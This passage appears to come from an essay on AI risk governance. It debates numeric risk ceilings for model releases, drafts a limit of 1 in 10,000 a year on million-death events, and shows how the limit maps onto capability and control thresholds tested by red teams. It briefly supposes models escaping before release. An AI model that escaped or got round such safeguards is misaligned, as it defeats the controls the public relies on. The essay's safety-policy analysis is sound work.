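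An estimate can be less precise the further it is from the limit. If the risk were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the tournament's median expert estimate of 3% would be about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the median superforecaster's 0.38% about 1 in 20,000. With an industry-wide ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for extinction, the expert would think the industry over the limit and the superforecaster would think it within the limit. With a ceiling of 1 in 1 million, both would think it far over, despite their eightfold disagreement.

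Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that both groups may be wrong in the same direction. They suspect that people who take up AI research or forecasting are more likely than others to believe AI could transform or destroy the world. Agreement between the groups is therefore weak evidence. But the objection is strongest against limits on extinction from all causes. A limit on one route to a smaller catastrophe is easier to work with, because assessors can divide the route into steps and measure some of them.

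### Who has to justify what

Besides questioning the accuracy of risk estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that wants to stop companies from releasing downloadable models must be able to explain the probability it is relying on to the people the restriction would harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because the people who want restrictions are the ones who cite high estimates. They don't object to private use of forecasts, which they say may help companies make decisions.

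But a company that releases a model because it believes the risk is tiny is also acting on a controversial belief, and everyone else bears the risk if that belief is false. It seems odd that a government should have to justify its estimate to the company when the company doesn't have to justify its own to anyone.

A defender of the asymmetry can answer that governments can fine and imprison people, whereas a company is only selling a product. In a free country, people don't usually have to prove that something is safe before they do it. If they did, anyone with a frightening story could stop anything. This is a good reply to Häggström, who puts the burden on developers to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. Taken literally, that standard would require a developer to stop whenever the evidence is poor.

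This objection is much weaker against a duty to disclose, because publishing a limit and an estimate restricts a company's freedom very little. A government could also impose the duty without relying on anybody's forecast of extinction, by applying it only to companies that state in their own policies that their models could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A duty to disclose probably meets this test, because it would be only a small burden if the models turned out to be harmless.

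The doubts about high estimates apply to low ones as well. A company that dismisses a critic's 10% as made up can't then reassure the public with a 1 in 50,000 that its own staff produced the same way. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high.

### Limits that inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues take a position between that of Collman and colleagues and that of Narayanan and Kapoor. They would let a risk limit inform a decision but not determine it. They advise companies to define a limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds, which are easier to test. If risk estimates improve, companies can use the limit more directly.

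On this view, a company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds permits more risk than the company's limit, and keep the threshold anyway because the model's benefits are large or because it distrusts the estimate. This is reasonable in any single case, but a company under commercial pressure can nearly always say that the benefits are large and the estimates poor. A figure that a company may exceed after consideration isn't strictly a ceiling, and outsiders who take it for one will be misled.

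Koessler and colleagues suggest a better option, in which exceeding the limit could change who makes the decision. The company would have to notify its board or a regulator, who could veto the release or would have to approve it. It might also have to run further tests with outside evaluators. This would prevent managers who want to sell the model from dismissing the estimate, without letting an unreliable estimate block a useful model by itself.

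### Disclosures short of a limit

A company that doesn't want to commit itself to a ceiling could publish something else.

| What the company publishes | What outsiders can do with it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasons for a release | Dispute the assumptions | How much worse the evidence would have to be for the company to stop |
| A range of risk estimates | Compare the range with their own estimates and apply their own limit | Whether the company has a limit |
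| A capability threshold and the risk it is meant to keep | Check the test results, and ask how the company got from the test to the risk | Whether the risk model is right |
| A numeric limit and its estimates | Object to either one, and notice when an estimate exceeds the limit | Whether the estimates are right |

Outsiders need different information depending on whether any of them can stop a release. A regulator with that power can apply its own limit, so it mainly needs the range of the developer's risk estimate and the evidence behind it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerances set in advance. Where no regulator can stop a release, the developer's limit is the only one that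 applies, so the public has a much stronger interest in knowing it.

The third row of the table is probably the best choice for a company that accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts. The fictional rule from Campos and colleagues includes a clause about keeping the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. From that clause, a critic can see what the rule is for and can argue that a model that solves 60% of the exercises creates a 5% risk. Without it, she has only a test score, and as Touzet and colleagues point out, capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not estimates of risk.

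### A draft limit

For a company that does decide to state a ceiling, the wording matters as much as the figure. Here is a draft for a developer that expects to release ten models a year:

> The models the company releases in any calendar year may together add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the probability that a single event kills at least a million people worldwide within five years of a release. The company counts deaths caused by a model's actions or by people who use it, through pathways on a published list. It compares the risk with a world in which nobody has released a model of similar ability. The upper estimate for the year's releases must stay below the ceiling. If it doesn't, the company will withhold the model, or restrict access if the model is already released, and tell its regulator within three days.

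SaferAI's dialogue defines the harm as a million deaths. The draft treats a million deaths and eight billion alike, so the company needs a separate and much lower ceiling for extinction. Regulators in other industries often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 1 billion a year for one that kills 1,000. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the rule would set a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. Nobody could estimate a risk from AI that finely, so a company can't simply copy the rule.

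A limit on the risk from one cause of catastrophe should be lower than a limit on the risk from all causes. US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risk from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in 1 million each, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in 1 million for all three, which is about the same total. The draft includes harm that terrorists do with a model but excludes indirect effects, such as deaths among workers who lose their jobs to it. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar distinction in response to the objection that AI, like electricity, has far too many consequences for its developers to foresee.

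The hardest question about scope is how to treat dangers nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues say that a company could meet their demand with a statement such as "We estimate a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated". But 5% is 500 times the draft's ceiling of 1 in 10,000, so a company that believed this estimate and counted unforeseen pathways could release nothing. The draft therefore covers only a published list of pathways, which makes it usable but leaves out what may be most of the risk. An honest company would publish its estimate for unforeseen pathways beside the ceiling, so that nobody mistakes the ceiling for the total risk.

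The draft also covers only releases. A company whose models could escape or be stolen before release would have to count the risk from training runs and internal use toward the same ceiling.

The draft contains two periods. All releases in a calendar year share one ceiling, and a death counts if it occurs within five years of the release. Koessler and colleagues note that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years. If the company counted only deaths within the same year, it could release a model that was very useful to weapon builders and stay within its limit.

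**The baseline.** Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues favour limiting the absolute increase in risk, since 5% more fatal heart attacks would be a much greater harm than 5% more fatal shark attacks. They also warn that if each company takes its rivals' models as given, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The draft avoids this by assuming that nobody has released a model of similar ability. But assessors must then estimate the risk in a hypothetical world, and the limit will sometimes stop a release that would have made little difference in the real one.

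Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly set a risk ceiling by looking at the risks people already take, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying produces very different ceilings for large accidents. In one survey, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year.

Weighing expected harms against benefits is more informative here. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths from each year's releases means 100 expected deaths, so by the break-even formula the releases would need benefits worth at least about 100 lives. A popular model could plausibly provide benefits that large, even with the tenfold margin that Saunders wants. The same ceiling on the probability of extinction would mean 800,000 expected deaths.

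A company may also treat a ceiling as an allowance and use all of it. British nuclear regulators guard against this with two figures. They consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A second, lower figure of this kind would improve the draft.

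### Adding up releases

The draft limits the risk from a year's releases together because limits on single releases add up. Häggström warns that anyone who accepts a 2% risk of extinction from one model will presumably accept it from the next, and from each rival's models too. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one of *n* releases ends in catastrophe is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

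This reaches 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35.

If the risks aren't independent, the total could be as low as 2%. For example, all of a company's models might be dangerous if its theory of alignment is wrong, and none if it is right. But then each safe release would be evidence that the theory is right, so the company should lower its estimate for the next one. If it still puts the risk at 2% every time, after accounting for every earlier release that went well, the total passes 50% at the 35th release, whether or not the risks have a common cause.

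For small risks, it is simpler to add the probabilities. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never greater than that sum, whether or not the disasters are independent. Ten releases in a year, each with a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, therefore can't exceed the annual ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the assessors' upper estimate for one of the ten models is 3 in 100,000 before safeguards. A company that applied the 1 in 10,000 ceiling to each release separately would go ahead, because the estimate is well below it. Under the annual ceiling, however, the estimate is three times the model's equal share. The company could add safeguards that cut the risk by two-thirds, release the model as it is and hold the other nine to about 0.8 in 100,000 each, or release it as it is and cancel two of the others, leaving the remaining seven at 1 in 100,000 each. Campos and colleagues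 describe a risk tolerance as a "budget" that developers can divide in this way, giving more to the models or abilities they expect to bring the greatest benefits.

A shared ceiling also removes the advantage of describing one large release as several small ones, but it applies to only one company. If five developers each used the full 1 in 10,000, their combined risk would be up to 1 in 2,000 a year, or about 2% over 40 years. Only a regulator or an agreement among the companies could set a ceiling for all of them.

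### Which estimate must be below the ceiling

The draft compares the ceiling with the upper estimate, which amounts to the worst-case rule. In practice, a company would have to say whose estimates count. If it asks ten assessors and uses the highest answer, one assessor with an unusually high estimate can stop every release. It could use the second-highest answer instead, provided it chooses that method before it sees any of the estimates. It would also have to commit to a fixed set of tests, because otherwise it has a reason to skip tests that might raise the upper estimate.

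The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled uncertainty differently in its safety goals of 1986. One objective was that, for a person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The commission compared its objectives with the mean of the estimated risk, but it also expected its staff to quantify and understand the main uncertainties.

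Using the mean of a risk estimate is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a company's estimate ranges from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000, and it considers each tenfold step within that range equally likely. The median is about 1 in 32,000, but the mean is about 1 in 7,000 because the highest values contribute most of it. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the company would release the model using the median but not the mean.

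But to use a mean, the company must say how likely each part of the range is. Reactor engineers could base this partly on records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no such records for catastrophes, and different ways of spreading probability over the same range can lead to opposite decisions. Until they have a better basis for these probabilities, the upper estimate is easier to defend, even though it will stop some safe models.

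The commission also didn't base its decisions on the numbers alone. It used the goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general needed new safety measures. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (1995), it called probabilistic methods "a valuable complement to deterministic engineering approaches", which set requirements that a plant must meet however unlikely the accident. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of probabilistic and deterministic methods in all five industries they examined, from aviation to finance. They think the AI industry should adopt this mix, but that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand.

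### From the ceiling to working rules

Staff who run tests can't check a model against a risk tolerance of "1 in 100,000". Campos and colleagues would translate the tolerance into pairs of thresholds that staff can measure. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often people get round them. Whenever a model reaches a risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the paired control threshold.

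The model with an upper estimate of 3 in 100,000 can show how this works, with made-up figures for a single pathway. Suppose there is at most a 3% chance that a group capable of building a biological weapon will try to use the model within five years. Without safeguards, there is at most a 10% chance that the model gives the group the help it lacks. If it does, there is at most a 1% chance that the group goes on to kill a million people. Multiplying the three gives

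0.03 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 3 in 100,000.

The company can't do much about the 3% or the 1%, so to bring the total down to 1 in 100,000, it has to reduce the 10% to a control threshold of about 3.3%, or 1 in 30. The company can also use this figure as a capability threshold, because a model that would give such a group the help it lacks less than 1 time in 30 without safeguards doesn't need safeguards for this pathway.

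The company can test the figure of 1 in 30 directly. If it hires 89 skilled teams to try to get the help, and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 30, provided the teams are as capable and persistent as real attackers. If a few succeed, the safeguards aren't good enough.

The estimates of 3% and 1% can't come from laboratory experiments. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, for example by asking which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by ten percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply to the experts' answers too. But because the estimates are stated as numbers, a critic who thinks that 3% should be 30% can say so and calculate that the safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 300 attempts.

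### What follows a breach

Campos and colleagues say that a company that can't reach the control threshold must pause development until it can. They concede that developers have few safeguards against the most serious dangers, so developers can mainly vary how capable they make the model. They also want companies to set the tolerance and the thresholds before the final training run, because strong containment takes a long time to build and because companies close to a release deadline face commercial pressure to cut corners on safety.

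The estimate may also rise after release, perhaps because somebody finds a new way around the safeguards or because criminals use the model more than the company expected. A company that runs the model on its own computers can then restrict access or withdraw it, but one that has let people download the model can't get it back. It would need to hold such a model to a lower limit from the start, to leave room for a later increase.

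Some breaches of the limit will be false alarms, and a company that can never override its limit may withhold a valuable and harmless model because of one poor estimate. If the company wants to allow exceptions, it should say in advance who can grant them, and that person's pay shouldn't depend on the model's sales. It should also publish each exception with the estimate and the reasons. Three exceptions in a year would suggest that the company will accept a risk above 1 in 10,000 or that it doesn't believe its own estimates, and outsiders could ask which is true.
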